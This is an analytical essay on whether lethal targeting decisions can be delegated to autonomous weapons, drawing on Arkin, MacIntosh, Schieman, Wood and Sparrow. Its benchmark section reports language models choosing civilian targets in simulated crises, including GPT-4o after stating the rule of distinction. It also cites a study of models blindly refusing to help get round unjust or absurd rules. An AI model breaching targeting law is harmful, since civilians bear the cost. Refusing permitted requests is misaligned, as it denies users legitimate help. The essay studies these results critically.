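# Are decisions to kill in war simple enough to delegate to machines?

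## What does it mean to call a decision to kill in war simple or mechanical?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition like this in 2012, and Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, notes that Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental groups have generally adopted similar wording. Some weapons already in use fit this definition. Warships have for decades carried close-in weapon systems, guns with an automatic mode in which a computer selects and fires at incoming missiles when there are too many for a human operator. Israel's Harpy, a cruise missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, arguably fits too.

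Government experts have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an international treaty, to discuss what control people should keep over autonomous weapons. According to *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a guide from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), most states want people to have more control than a last chance to abort an attack. These states have struggled to agree on what further control people should have.

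One defence of autonomous weapons starts from the decision and not from the machine. Killing in war, on this view, follows published rules and concerns targets that a trained observer can recognise, so it asks less of whoever decides than most moral decisions do. This is the argument from simplicity, and its bare form is short:

1. Decisions to kill in war are simpler, or more mechanical, than other moral decisions.
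2. People may delegate simple decisions to machines.
3. So people may delegate decisions to kill in war to machines.

Defenders of autonomous weapons rarely state all three lines of the argument. The first is the easiest to find in print. Park's *Ronald C. Arkin* summarizes the 2009 book in which Arkin, an American roboticist, designed an "artificial conscience" for military robots. It reports Arkin's view that battlefield ethics is easier to embed in a machine than ethics elsewhere. MacIntosh (2014) comes closer to the whole argument in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*. He says that much of moral and legal life consists of people trying to discipline themselves to rules, and that computer programs run on rules. He concludes that people should automate the administration and enforcement of law as far as they can.

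Both men hedge, with Arkin calling the work "no simple task" in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and MacIntosh granting that even the rule-following parts of morality are "relatively hard" to hand to robots. Arkin's main reason for delegating is a different one, that machines without fear, anger or any need to protect themselves might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

The hedges point to a gap in the argument, because only its first premise is comparative. A decision to kill in war might be simpler than decisions about raising a child or sentencing a burglar and still be far too hard for any machine. A defender of the argument therefore has to claim that the decision is simple *enough* for a machine to make, and say in what respect and by what standard.

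The second premise is a moral claim, so no amount of engineering can establish it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, starts from the idea that lethal force has "a distinctive moral and legal status" and that decisions to use it call for human judgement and accountability. Someone could accept this and still think the decisions are easy to get right, because they could believe that people ought to make certain decisions themselves, even easy ones.

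### A vehicle beside a village

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these claims. A sensor reports only that an armoured vehicle is stopped on a road beside a village.

Just war theory separates justice in going to war (*jus ad bellum*) from justice in fighting it (*jus in bello*). A side can meet one standard and fail the other, as when an aggressor's troops spare every civilian or a country defending itself bombs a market. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) takes the theory as background to its work on mixed units of soldiers and robots. The laws of war, meaning the treaties and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict, deal with *jus in bello*. Most of the rules discussed below are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose text *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*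 examines in defending the legality of autonomous weapons.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objects. For the vehicle, they must find out whether it belongs to the enemy's forces or is, say, a large bulldozer. Enemy soldiers are also protected once they are hors de combat, or out of the fight, which means they are in their adversary's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The protocol covers anyone who "should be recognized" to be in this condition, so an attacker cannot excuse himself just by saying he did not notice.

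The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, including through their choice of weapon and method. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack can be proportionate even if the attacker knows it will kill civilians. If the vehicle is a tank and two villagers are standing near it, the rules alone do not settle whether anyone may fire.

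In addition to the law, armies have rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when a force may fire. These may be stricter than the law but never looser. For policy reasons, a commander might forbid all strikes near inhabited houses, even if the law would allow some of them.

The argument from simplicity depends most on status-based targeting, which means attacking people because they belong to the enemy's forces, whatever they are doing at the time. If a vehicle belongs to the enemy's forces, its crew are lawful targets even while they eat lunch. The exceptions are medical personnel, chaplains, and anyone hors de combat, such as soldiers who have surrendered or are incapacitated by wounds.

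### Five senses of "simple"

Someone who calls the decision about the vehicle simple may mean that the rules exist in writing. A news report quoted in *robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009), a blog post about Arkin's project, said that an independent war robot is easier to create than many other kinds of AI because the laws of war are "clearly stated in numerous treaties". If that is right, engineers have a text to start from and everyone else has a standard to hold the machine to. But a written rule need not be codifiable, in the sense of giving the right answer without further judgement. The word "excessive" is in the written rules, for example, but deciding what counts as excessive takes judgement. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* describes many of the provisions on targeting as open-textured and highly dependent on context, and Carswell, writing about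 rules of engagement, finds that the law does not translate easily into coherent guidance for armed forces. Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, goes further and argues that distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement.

Others mean that the decision has few options. *Communications of the ACM*, reporting on Arkin's work, described robots choosing to "either shoot or hold their fire", and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, defines autonomous weapons partly by their "kill–no–kill decisions". If the choice is binary, the machine's output is simple, but picking the right output can still be hard, as it can be for a jury choosing between two verdicts.

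Soldiers often have more options than firing or holding fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shoot from the roof of a small apartment building and the soldiers below do not know whether families are inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach the building and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between the soldiers and anyone living there. The case of the armoured vehicle allows at least as many options, since someone could send a drone for a closer look, wait until the vehicle has left the village, or use a smaller munition. Anyone who builds a weapon that can only fire or hold fire rules out those other options in advance.

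The claim may instead be that the task is recognition. For attacks on equipment in wars between states, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls the core of distinction "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", such as identifying a tank, a jet fighter or a bunker. If so, a reliable sensor and classifier could do the identifying, which is a large part of the work. But the article says attackers must still minimise the risk to nearby civilians and judge whether the expected harm is excessive, demands it describes as "contextual and nuanced".

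MacIntosh, by contrast, thinks the low-level perceptual skills that people share with animals, such as identifying the items around them, are the hardest to automate, and the "higher" functions behind law and morality are the easiest. He was writing in 2014, and machine vision has improved a great deal since, so his ranking may be out of date. Even so, two defenders of autonomous weapons consider opposite parts of the task simple, and a critic may fairly suspect that each has underrated the part they find easy.

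Status-based targeting rests on the claim that the target's status settles the moral question in advance, so nobody has to ask whether the driver of the vehicle is a conscript or hates the war. If this were true, it would help the defender more than anything so far, because the machine would be applying a moral verdict that human beings had already reached. But the claim depends partly on whether membership of an army is enough to make a person liable to be killed, so that killing them does them no wrong, and moral theorists dispute this. Status can also lapse within seconds, as when the crew climb out with their hands up. And the law permits attacks on combatants without requiring them, so a target's status does not settle whether to shoot. Horowitz reports that critics of autonomous weapons point to the soldier who spares a lawful target because the man looks about to surrender, where a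 robot would follow its order.

Lastly, a decision to kill might be called mechanical because soldiers act by drill and order. MacIntosh points out that legal and military institutions have layers, and that people lower down carry out the decisions of those above them "as if automatically". If the gunner whom an officer orders to fire on the vehicle contributes only obedience and aim, then putting a machine in the gunner's place removes no judgement from the process. But this applies only to the gunner, since the officer certainly decided something. It also describes how soldiers behave, which does not settle how they ought to behave.

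### Which decision?

Van Diggelen and colleagues deny what all of these descriptions assume, that there is one decision to describe. Drawing on Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, they describe a chain of 24 stages from the political choice to go to war to the execution of an attack, and conclude that it has no single moral decision maker. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli draw the chain as an iceberg, with only the last stages above the water. The Spanish edition, UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), lists every stage. The last column below applies the stages to the constructed case.

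| Level | Stages | What people decide | For the armoured vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 2 | Whether to intervene by force; political aims and any mandate | Whether there is a war at all |
| Strategic | 4 | Military objectives; a civilian casualty threshold; permitted kinds of target; rules of engagement | Whether enemy armour is a permitted target, and who must approve a strike near homes |
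| Operational | 7 | Goals for the forces in the field; analysis, validation, nomination and ranking of targets; choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm; approval | Whether hitting armour on this road serves the campaign |
| Tactical planning | 5 | Target details; weapon effects; contingencies; equipment; the mission briefing | Which munitions the aircraft carries, and what its crew hear about the village |
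| Tactical execution | 6 | Search; location and identification; tracking; targeting; attack or cancellation; assessment | The sensor's report, the closer look, the shot and the count afterwards |

Both kinds of justice apply in the chain, since the decision to intervene has to meet the rules on going to war, and the later stages have to meet the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The chain also includes a civilian casualty threshold, which is the number of civilian deaths an operation may cause before its commanders must ask a higher authority for special permission. UNIDIR warns against confusing this threshold with proportionality, since an attack can fall under the threshold and still be excessive for what it achieves.

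The scheme is simplified, takes its terms largely from Western doctrine, and covers planned targeting operations. It leaves out self-defence and direct contact between opposing forces, where training and standing orders may be almost the only steps that come before a soldier under fire shoots. The vehicle falls between these cases, and UNIDIR would class it as a dynamic target, one that turns up too late for the full deliberate process, so commanders go through largely the same steps in much less time.

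The argument that decisions to kill are simple is most plausible for those at the bottom of the table, but even these involve more than pulling a trigger. At the targeting stage, somebody may still have to consider the rules of engagement, the likely harm to civilians and the danger to friendly troops, and may have to call off the attack at any point before the weapon strikes.

The people higher up decided about kinds of target, not about this vehicle, and they did so without knowing this road or this village. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and contrast it with control at the moment the moral problem arises. Deciding early leaves more time for thought, but the decision then rests on less accurate information about the situation. They say that human beings "premade" the moral decision when a guided torpedo left the ship. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes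 when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and less sure again about an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They find no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

An officer who has studied the report and sends a guided missile at the vehicle has made a decision, good or bad, about both the vehicle and the village. An officer who launches a loitering weapon with instructions to destroy any armoured vehicle on that stretch of road in the next six hours may have made no decision about either. Both cases end with a munition striking a vehicle, and "simple recognition" would describe that last step equally well in each. But in the second case, the weapon may strike beside a village without the officer ever having considered whether it should.

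Much higher-level decisions can also be delegated. Horowitz distinguishes three kinds of autonomous system: munitions; platforms, such as an aircraft that chooses its own targets; and operational systems, which would plan a campaign and direct other forces, perhaps after deciding whether to fight at all. In 2016 he found no operational system even in development. Arkin's proposals are much narrower, since they concern conduct in war and not the choice to wage it. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, likewise discusses autonomous weapons on the condition that humans continue to make the critical decisions about when and how to employ them. The machine then decides only what those humans have left open, which may be simple on an empty stretch of sea but very difficult beside a village.

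## Do written laws of war make the decision programmable?

Of all the reasons for calling the decision simple, the existence of written rules comes closest to an engineering plan. Nobody has agreed on a code for raising children, but states have been writing codes for war since the nineteenth century, and armies print short versions on cards for soldiers to carry. An engineer can try to translate these rules into a program.

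### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin (2015) asks only that robots have "bounded morality", which means keeping to moral standards within the situations they were designed for, and does not claim that they could handle ethics in general. His examples are clearing a room, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He would use such robots in high-intensity wars between states but not in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He also wants them to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them.

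The design in Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, centers on the ethical governor, which he named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapon, and allows or blocks each action the software proposes.

Arkin begins with the set of all actions open to the robot in its present situation. Some of these are lethal, and only some of the lethal ones are ethically permissible. The governor has to keep every lethal action the robot carries out inside that smallest set, and it does so with two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and rule actions out, such as firing on somebody who has surrendered. Obligations come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement and call for an action, such as destroying enemy armour inside a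 marked zone. The robot may use lethal force only if

- the action violates none of the prohibitions, and
- at least one obligation calls for it.

The robot does not fire if the attack would violate even one prohibition, or if it has no obligation to attack, even when the target is lawful. The law permits such attacks but does not require them, so the obligation has to come from someone's orders. The governor also compares the available weapons and aim points to find a combination that limits civilian harm, and it blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the target's importance, which people have to rate beforehand.

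Before the mission, a separate component shows the operator which obligations and prohibitions are in force, and the operator has to accept responsibility for letting the robot kill under them. The system records that acceptance so a later inquiry can find out who gave it.

In one of the book's test cases, from Afghanistan in 2006, American officers watched a large group of Taliban fighters through a drone's camera and held their fire, reportedly because the men were standing in a cemetery. The governor handles a case like this well, because someone can mark the cemeteries on a map and add a prohibition, which the robot can follow without understanding the reason for it.

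A competent programmer could write the logic of the test in an afternoon, but its terms are hard to apply. Before the governor can apply the prohibition on shooting people who have surrendered, something has to determine whether a particular person has surrendered. Arkin acknowledges the difficulty in his article on ethical autonomy. He calls the work "very preliminary", and his list of "daunting problems remaining" begins with turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use.

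Narrowing a robot's mission helps most when it also limits what the robot will encounter. Almost no civilians live in the Korean demilitarised zone, and nobody may wander through it, so a robot on guard there would seldom meet a case its designers had not considered. Clearing a room is also a narrow task, but the robot could find a family, a wounded fighter, or a teenager holding something that might be a phone, and the laws of war apply to all of them.

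### Is law already a kind of program?

Arkin treats the rules as material for a design, while MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, thinks law and automata have the same structure: "For robots are algorithm-driven; and so, in its fullest fruition, is law." He thinks the rule of law is meant to have people live under principles that apply to everyone impartially, and that human officials fall short of this because they are biased, get tired, act on impulse and cannot work out everything their principles imply. Programmers can take their time and have judges, legislators and interest groups check their work before a machine applies it under pressure. So he believes anyone who values the rule of law has a reason to automate it.

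MacIntosh gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that if it supplied weapons, its allies would use them to take revenge for old religious conflicts. He suggests that the government might do better to program autonomous weapons itself and send those. He also tries to lower the standard for the machine. In a justice system, evidence gatherers don't need to know how to select a jury, and the system does not collapse when one of them makes a mistake. Likewise, a machine would only need to do one job in the system as well as the fallible people who do it now.

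Impartiality is a good argument for delegating these decisions to machines, since a machine would not take revenge. But the value of applying a rule evenly depends on interpreting it correctly. A sergeant's misunderstanding of the law affects one patrol, whereas a software error affects every copy of the weapon.

MacIntosh concedes that he may be presupposing "a false conception of what law is". On what he calls the rote conception, law is the literal application of unambiguous rules. On the deliberation conception, people argue over ambiguous rules and over whether a rule applies to the case at hand. Automation suits rote law better. If the deliberation conception is right, MacIntosh still expects machines to handle at least parking fines and most tax returns.

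He then claims, more boldly, that even deliberation is easier to automate than it looks. He imagines a robot judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties have put forward, then searches past cases for premises that support it. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. He says that anyone who did not know the choice was random might find the verdict perfectly plausible, because a hard case has several defensible answers and "good enough is all that law ever is". For war, he imagines a program called WebGeneral that would ask platoon leaders about the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, then authorise or refuse the mission.

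The robot judge depends heavily on the court around it. Two lawyers have already narrowed the possible readings, both sides have been heard, and the loser can usually appeal. When a weapon's software decides whether to fire, nobody argues for the people in the village, and they cannot appeal afterwards. Two careful officers might defensibly disagree about whether to fire at the armoured vehicle, but that doesn't mean the villagers should accept a coin toss between their answers, because each officer would at least have considered the reasons against firing.

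### Where the rules run out

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, can hardly think of a better moral reason to adopt autonomous weapons than that they might reduce avoidable harm. His doubts are about what following a law requires, which he thinks people underestimate because they follow laws so easily.

He points out that laws are rules of very different kinds. A computer instruction names an exact condition and an exact act. Some laws are nearly as specific, but others are very abstract. Some forbid or require an act, while others only permit it. Laws also draw their authority from different sources. A child can tell a parent's order from a rule of chess without being able to explain how they differ, but an engineer would have to make the difference explicit for a machine.

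The words in a law can also change meaning. Schieman points to "proportionate", "necessary", "reasonable" and "suffering", and cites research in which people's everyday judgements of what is reasonable depended on social norms and context. If norms differ between communities, the same sentence may express a different rule in each.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". According to the US Army's 1956 manual, this prohibits assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which nobody could work out from the wording alone. Rules also rarely apply one at a time. Schieman describes a conflict between rules that soldiers met in counterinsurgencies. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical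 care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Correctly encoding the rule about the emblem would not settle whether a machine should fire on an unmarked pickup truck carrying a wounded man.

Of these difficulties, the variety of rules is probably the least serious for a defender of the governor, since Arkin's design already separates prohibitions from obligations, and software routinely handles rules of different rank. Schieman himself says that none of the difficulties need be permanent, because nature has solved them in human beings. The difficulty about meaning is more serious, and his own example is a good test of it. Article 57(4) of the First Additional Protocol requires each party to a conflict, in operations at sea or in the air, to take "all reasonable precautions to avoid losses of civilian lives and damage to civilian objects".

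Suppose a navy wants to build this rule into an armed unmanned boat. The boat has found an enemy patrol vessel, and a fishing boat is drifting four hundred metres from it.

The opening words are easy to apply, since the boat's position shows that it is at sea. The duty falls on a party to the conflict, which means a state and not a weapon, so the navy has to decide which precautions its people will take before launch and which it will leave to the boat. The party must also act in conformity with its other rights and duties under international law. This brings in much more law, but the navy's lawyers can turn some of it into lists, such as a list of the kinds of ship that nobody may attack.

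The next step is to consider precautions. The boat could wait for the fishermen to drift clear, warn them by radio, move in for a better look, fire from another angle or use a smaller weapon. It is possible to write a decent list of precautions, though not a complete one. The software might then estimate how much each one would reduce the danger to the fishermen and how much it would raise the chance that the patrol vessel escapes or fires first.

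The protocol doesn't define "all reasonable" precisely enough for a program to apply it. The program needs figures for how long to wait and how much risk of losing the target to accept for a given gain in safety, and the protocol contains neither. The navy could supply them, for example by setting a wait of up to ten minutes unless the chance of escape rises above one in five. The program would then run, but on figures chosen by the navy rather than set by the protocol, and in some cases they will be wrong. Ten minutes is far too long if the patrol vessel is shooting at a lifeboat, and too short if it is lying at anchor with cold engines. The navy can add an exception for urgent targets, but then it has to define "urgent". As Schieman observes, a high standard of reasonableness makes the article highly restrictive, while a low one makes it permissive.

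The same is true of other key terms. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is "feasible" to verify targets and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military, but this still gives no threshold. To decide whether expected civilian harm is excessive, lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. That test relies on the human judgement that the program is supposed to replace.

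So regulation supports both sides. Detailed rules narrow the choice. Once states have banned poison gas, a headquarters has listed places not to strike, and a commander has limited the mission to one kind of target, the person or machine carrying it out has fewer ways to go wrong. But the open terms govern much of what remains, and they are open because any fixed number would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. A large body of rules is also poor evidence that a decision is easy, since surgeons work under many written rules and surgery is still hard. In the US Army survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin cites against human soldiers, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical problems they were unsure how to handle, even after ethics training.

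### Does the argument about morality reach law?

Some philosophers think the problem goes beyond vague drafting. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that ethics depends on meanings, which a machine would have to grasp to tell what an action amounts to. Law often does too. A man who raises both arms may be surrendering, waving to a friend or luring soldiers closer to kill them, which the law treats as a crime. Sparrow is persuasive about what a machine would need to understand, but the decision to delegate may depend more on whether the machine gets such cases right. A system might do that by tracking patterns in how people behave, without understanding anything.

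Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that morality is not codifiable. On their account, nobody could write down universal rules that a person with no moral understanding could apply correctly in every situation. Moral rules have exceptions, and a competent person can see which exceptions count without consulting a further rule. If machines can only follow rules, they will sometimes go wrong where such a person would not. (The same article objects that machines could not act for the right reasons, which would hold even if they never made a mistake.)

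This argument does not carry over directly to law, because people make law. Most philosophers do not think a committee can settle a moral question by vote, but states could agree to forbid any air strike within five hundred metres of a marked hospital, and a program with accurate maps could apply that rule perfectly. Parts of the laws of war, such as the bans on particular weapons, already work like this. For these parts, defenders of the argument from simplicity are right that the decision can be codified, even if moral decisions cannot be.

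Other parts of the law require a judgement about whether a precaution is reasonable or a loss excessive. That judgement is partly moral, so making it requires the competence that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say no one can write down. States could replace "reasonable" and "excessive" with numbers, but that would change the law. An engineer who did it for them would be changing the law without their agreement.

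The argument also applies to deciding whether to obey the law. MacIntosh writes, "Knowing what law is means in part knowing that sometimes you should break it," and he doubts that some further law always covers the exception. Although he wants to automate law, he concedes that a machine able to take a full part in legal life would also have to take part in moral life.

Current language models do badly at a similar task. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting round rules that were illegitimate, deeply unjust, absurd or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with why the rule had lost its force, but still declined to help. The study tested requests from users, not orders to weapons. Many people would want a weapon to stick rigidly to its prohibitions, but they should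 be less happy for it to stick as rigidly to an order that a decent soldier would refuse.

A defender's better reply is that the programmer only has to keep the machine within the law, not translate the law into code. He could choose a strict reading of every vague term, so that the machine fires only when any reasonable reader would call the attack lawful, and leave all other cases to people. Arkin's default of holding fire fits this approach. For the unmanned boat, it might mean never firing while a fishing boat is anywhere near. Such a weapon would often do nothing, and commanders who are losing a battle will want to loosen the settings. The machine must also recognise when it is in one of the clear cases. Still, the proposal shows that vague law need not rule out every delegation.

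### Learning without explicit rules

Nobody may have to write the rules into the machine, although everything so far assumes that somebody does. MacIntosh suggests exposing a robot to people's "unsystematised moral reflexes" and letting it learn to copy them, even though no one can state the algorithm. Schieman considers the same reply, that commanders want machines whose actions comply with the law and need not care whether the machines follow rules. He has some sympathy for it, since such machines might leave all parties to a conflict considerably better off than human soldiers do.

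His first reservation is that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would not learn that targeting civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn something close, perhaps that targeting civilians is illegal other things being equal. Because nobody can see why a trained model produces its outputs, nobody could be confident that it had learned the right rule. His second reservation is that such systems do well on cases like those in their training data but struggle with unfamiliar ones.

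Language models learn from examples, as Schieman says, but their training text includes the treaties and much of what lawyers have written about them. They can therefore state the law and apply it in writing to newly invented cases. It is still uncertain whether the rules a model can state control what it recommends.

Several tests bear on this question. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) sent models requests that openly violated the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave them multiple-choice questions on US military rules. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had them recommend a course of action in scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had them choose targets over several turns of a simulated crisis.

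| Test | The model's task | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues, June 2025 | Refuse an unlawful request | 322 prompts, 8 models | Most models refused over 90% |
| Drinkall, October 2025 | Choose targets in a crisis | 90 simulations, 3 models | All three chose civilian targets; breach rates of 16.7% to 66.7% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2026 | Recommend a course of action | 136 scenarios, 9 models | 31.0% to 92.0% compliance with legal constraints |
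| Johns and colleagues, May 2026 | Pick the right answer from three | 519 questions, 21 models | 81.1% to 95.4% correct |

The figures for the refusal test come from *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which describes the results as encouraging. They are, but illegality is seldom as obvious in real targeting decisions as it is in a request for advice on targeting civilians.

The models' high multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that they can judge whether an attack is lawful. In one sample item, destroying a target would bring a "significant" military advantage but probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other items, such as one about a senior officer's financial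 disclosure, have nothing to do with force. Johns and colleagues found that the models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. The researchers warn against reading a high score as "readiness for autonomous use".

Models score lower on harder legal questions in a related field, human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) built realistic scenarios, annotated by lawyers and other professionals, and tested separate steps of legal reasoning up to proposing a remedy. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, where 1 is perfect. Because the test is a pilot and human rights law is a different body of law from the laws of war, the result is only weak evidence that multiple-choice questions overstate the models' ability.

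Li and colleagues tested models on scenarios closer to a targeting decision, with human shields, cultural sites and buildings that had both civilian and military uses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with 92.0% of the legal constraints it encountered. Across all models, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The models more often failed to identify a constraint than identified it and violated it anyway. Reasoning at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the models that could do it.

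The three smallest models did far worse, with compliance of 31.0% to 38.5%. Their results matter because a weapon that has lost its radio link may have to rely on a model small enough to run on board. When the researchers compressed these models further to save memory and time, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and most answers still took longer than the five seconds they allowed for a tactical decision.

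The scenarios also gave clearer information than a battlefield would. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, the best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction, whereas a cautious officer might have asked for another look. All these figures are for models from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

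The tests partly show whether the stated rule controls the decision. GPT-4o took three of them. It refused over 98% of the openly unlawful requests and got 95.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, but in Drinkall's simulations it chose civilian targets, as did the other two models. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Still, a model that can state the rule of distinction and then breaks it comes close to what Schieman feared, a system that has learned something resembling the law.

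This makes it hard to show that a learning system is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to demonstrate, in an explainable and verifiable way, that their use of AI in targeting complies with international law. Nobody can read a trained model like a rulebook, so much of the evidence has to come from tests, and somebody has to decide which test answers are right.

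Li and colleagues had to solve this problem for their own study. Three experts in military law broke principles such as proportionality down into checklists, which a panel of three language models used to mark the answers. All three were also among the models being tested, which is a reason for caution about the scores. The researchers then tested how well five models could do the marking, using 27 scenarios that human experts had already judged. With the checklists, the models' verdicts matched the experts' 88.9% of the time on average. Without them, the figure fell to 71.1%, and the share of lawful decisions wrongly marked as unlawful rose from 6.2% to 20.0%. Although a learning system may not need explicit rules to run, these researchers needed rules written by human lawyers to check whether it was obeying the law.

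## Can finding a lawful target be reduced to recognising objects?

The tests of language models described each scene in words, so no model had to recognise that a shape beside a road was a tank. A weapon in the field has to do that first. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that in many wars recognising such objects is most of what distinction requires (*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, *Texas National Security Review*, winter 2026).

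Wood sorts wars by how easily an observer can see who is fighting. In what he calls international armed conflict, both sides wear uniforms and use recognisably military equipment. In non-international conflict, the fighters on at least one side look like civilians. He admits that real wars fit these labels only loosely, since civilians fought on a large scale in parts of the Second World War.

Armies of similar strength spend much of their effort destroying each other's equipment, and a weapon that targets equipment needs only to match a signature, which may not be visual. Anti-radiation missiles follow radar emissions, some anti-tank weapons detect engine noise or ground vibration, and missile defences use speed and heading. Such sensors can still mistake an excavator for a tank, but Wood thinks these mistakes are predictable and holds the commander responsible for avoiding them. An army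 that knows its weapon can make this mistake should take that into account before using it near a building site. The weapon itself is not unlawful just because some uses of it would be.

The machine would identify human targets by their clothing, and it would have to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could from the same position. Wood says machines can already do this, though he relies on publications from 2016 and 2020.

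Wood's case is strongest for objects that are military by nature. The First Additional Protocol defines a military objective more widely, as an object whose "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A camera can recognise a tank, but a farmhouse may qualify because a headquarters has moved into it, and a bridge because of where it stands. Wood himself notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. A weapon could identify a pickup truck without detecting which of these the truck was being used for. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives the opposite example of an old tank parked in a playground for children to climb on.

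### Surrender as a visible act

Critics often say that a machine cannot recognise surrender because it is an intention, and machines cannot read minds. Wood replies that the protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" the intention, so the attacker does not have to guess at it. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol lists recognised signs: soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out, aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. These acts usually also leave the person unable to do harm, and somebody who shouts that he surrenders but keeps shooting has no protection.

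This answers the objection about reading minds. Machines may even have an advantage, because a robot that treats all raised hands as surrender risks only itself if the gesture is a trick and no soldiers are nearby. Wood cites South Korean sentry guns as evidence that machines can recognise the signs, but in his footnote he says only that these systems "are claimed" to have long had the ability.

The weapon still has to perceive a gesture of surrender, and the sensors that make tanks easy to find are bad at this. A seismic sensor cannot detect a white flag, and a missile that follows radar emissions cannot detect that the crew has climbed out with their hands up. Wood grants that surrendering crews and wounded people lying around their vehicles present further challenges, but he thinks these can be overcome. Sparrow mentions a possible remedy, a convention that all combatants carry a "surrender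 beacon". He thinks this is more practical for vehicles and ships than for individual soldiers. Each side would also have to trust the other's beacons.

### Restricted domains

Sparrow thinks other critics of autonomous weapons have exaggerated how hard it is for machines to identify targets. His argument concerns restricted domains, which are places and types of target with few civilians or civilian objects present, such as undersea combat. He wrote in 2016 that existing systems could already reliably tell military from civilian equipment in several of these domains. He said the claim that autonomous weapons would never be able to do this "simply looks false". But he thought the difficulties were profound when fighting insurgents or infantry in towns, and that computers were unlikely to overcome them "for the foreseeable future".

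The table sets out his domains, with examples from both him and Wood.

| Domain | What the weapon must tell apart | What stays difficult | Sparrow's view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea | Warships from merchant vessels | A crippled vessel | Tractable |
| Air-to-air | Military aircraft from airliners | Surrender beyond visual range | Tractable |
| Counter-artillery and attacks on air defences | Guns and military radars from civilian equipment | Civilians living close by | Tractable |
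| Anti-armour | Tanks from cars, lorries, diggers and tractors | Crews giving up; the tank in the playground | Tractable |
| Infantry in towns | Soldiers from civilians, medics and peacekeepers | The wounded | Intractable |
| Insurgents in towns | People taking part in the fighting from everyone else | Armed civilians; lookouts | Intractable |

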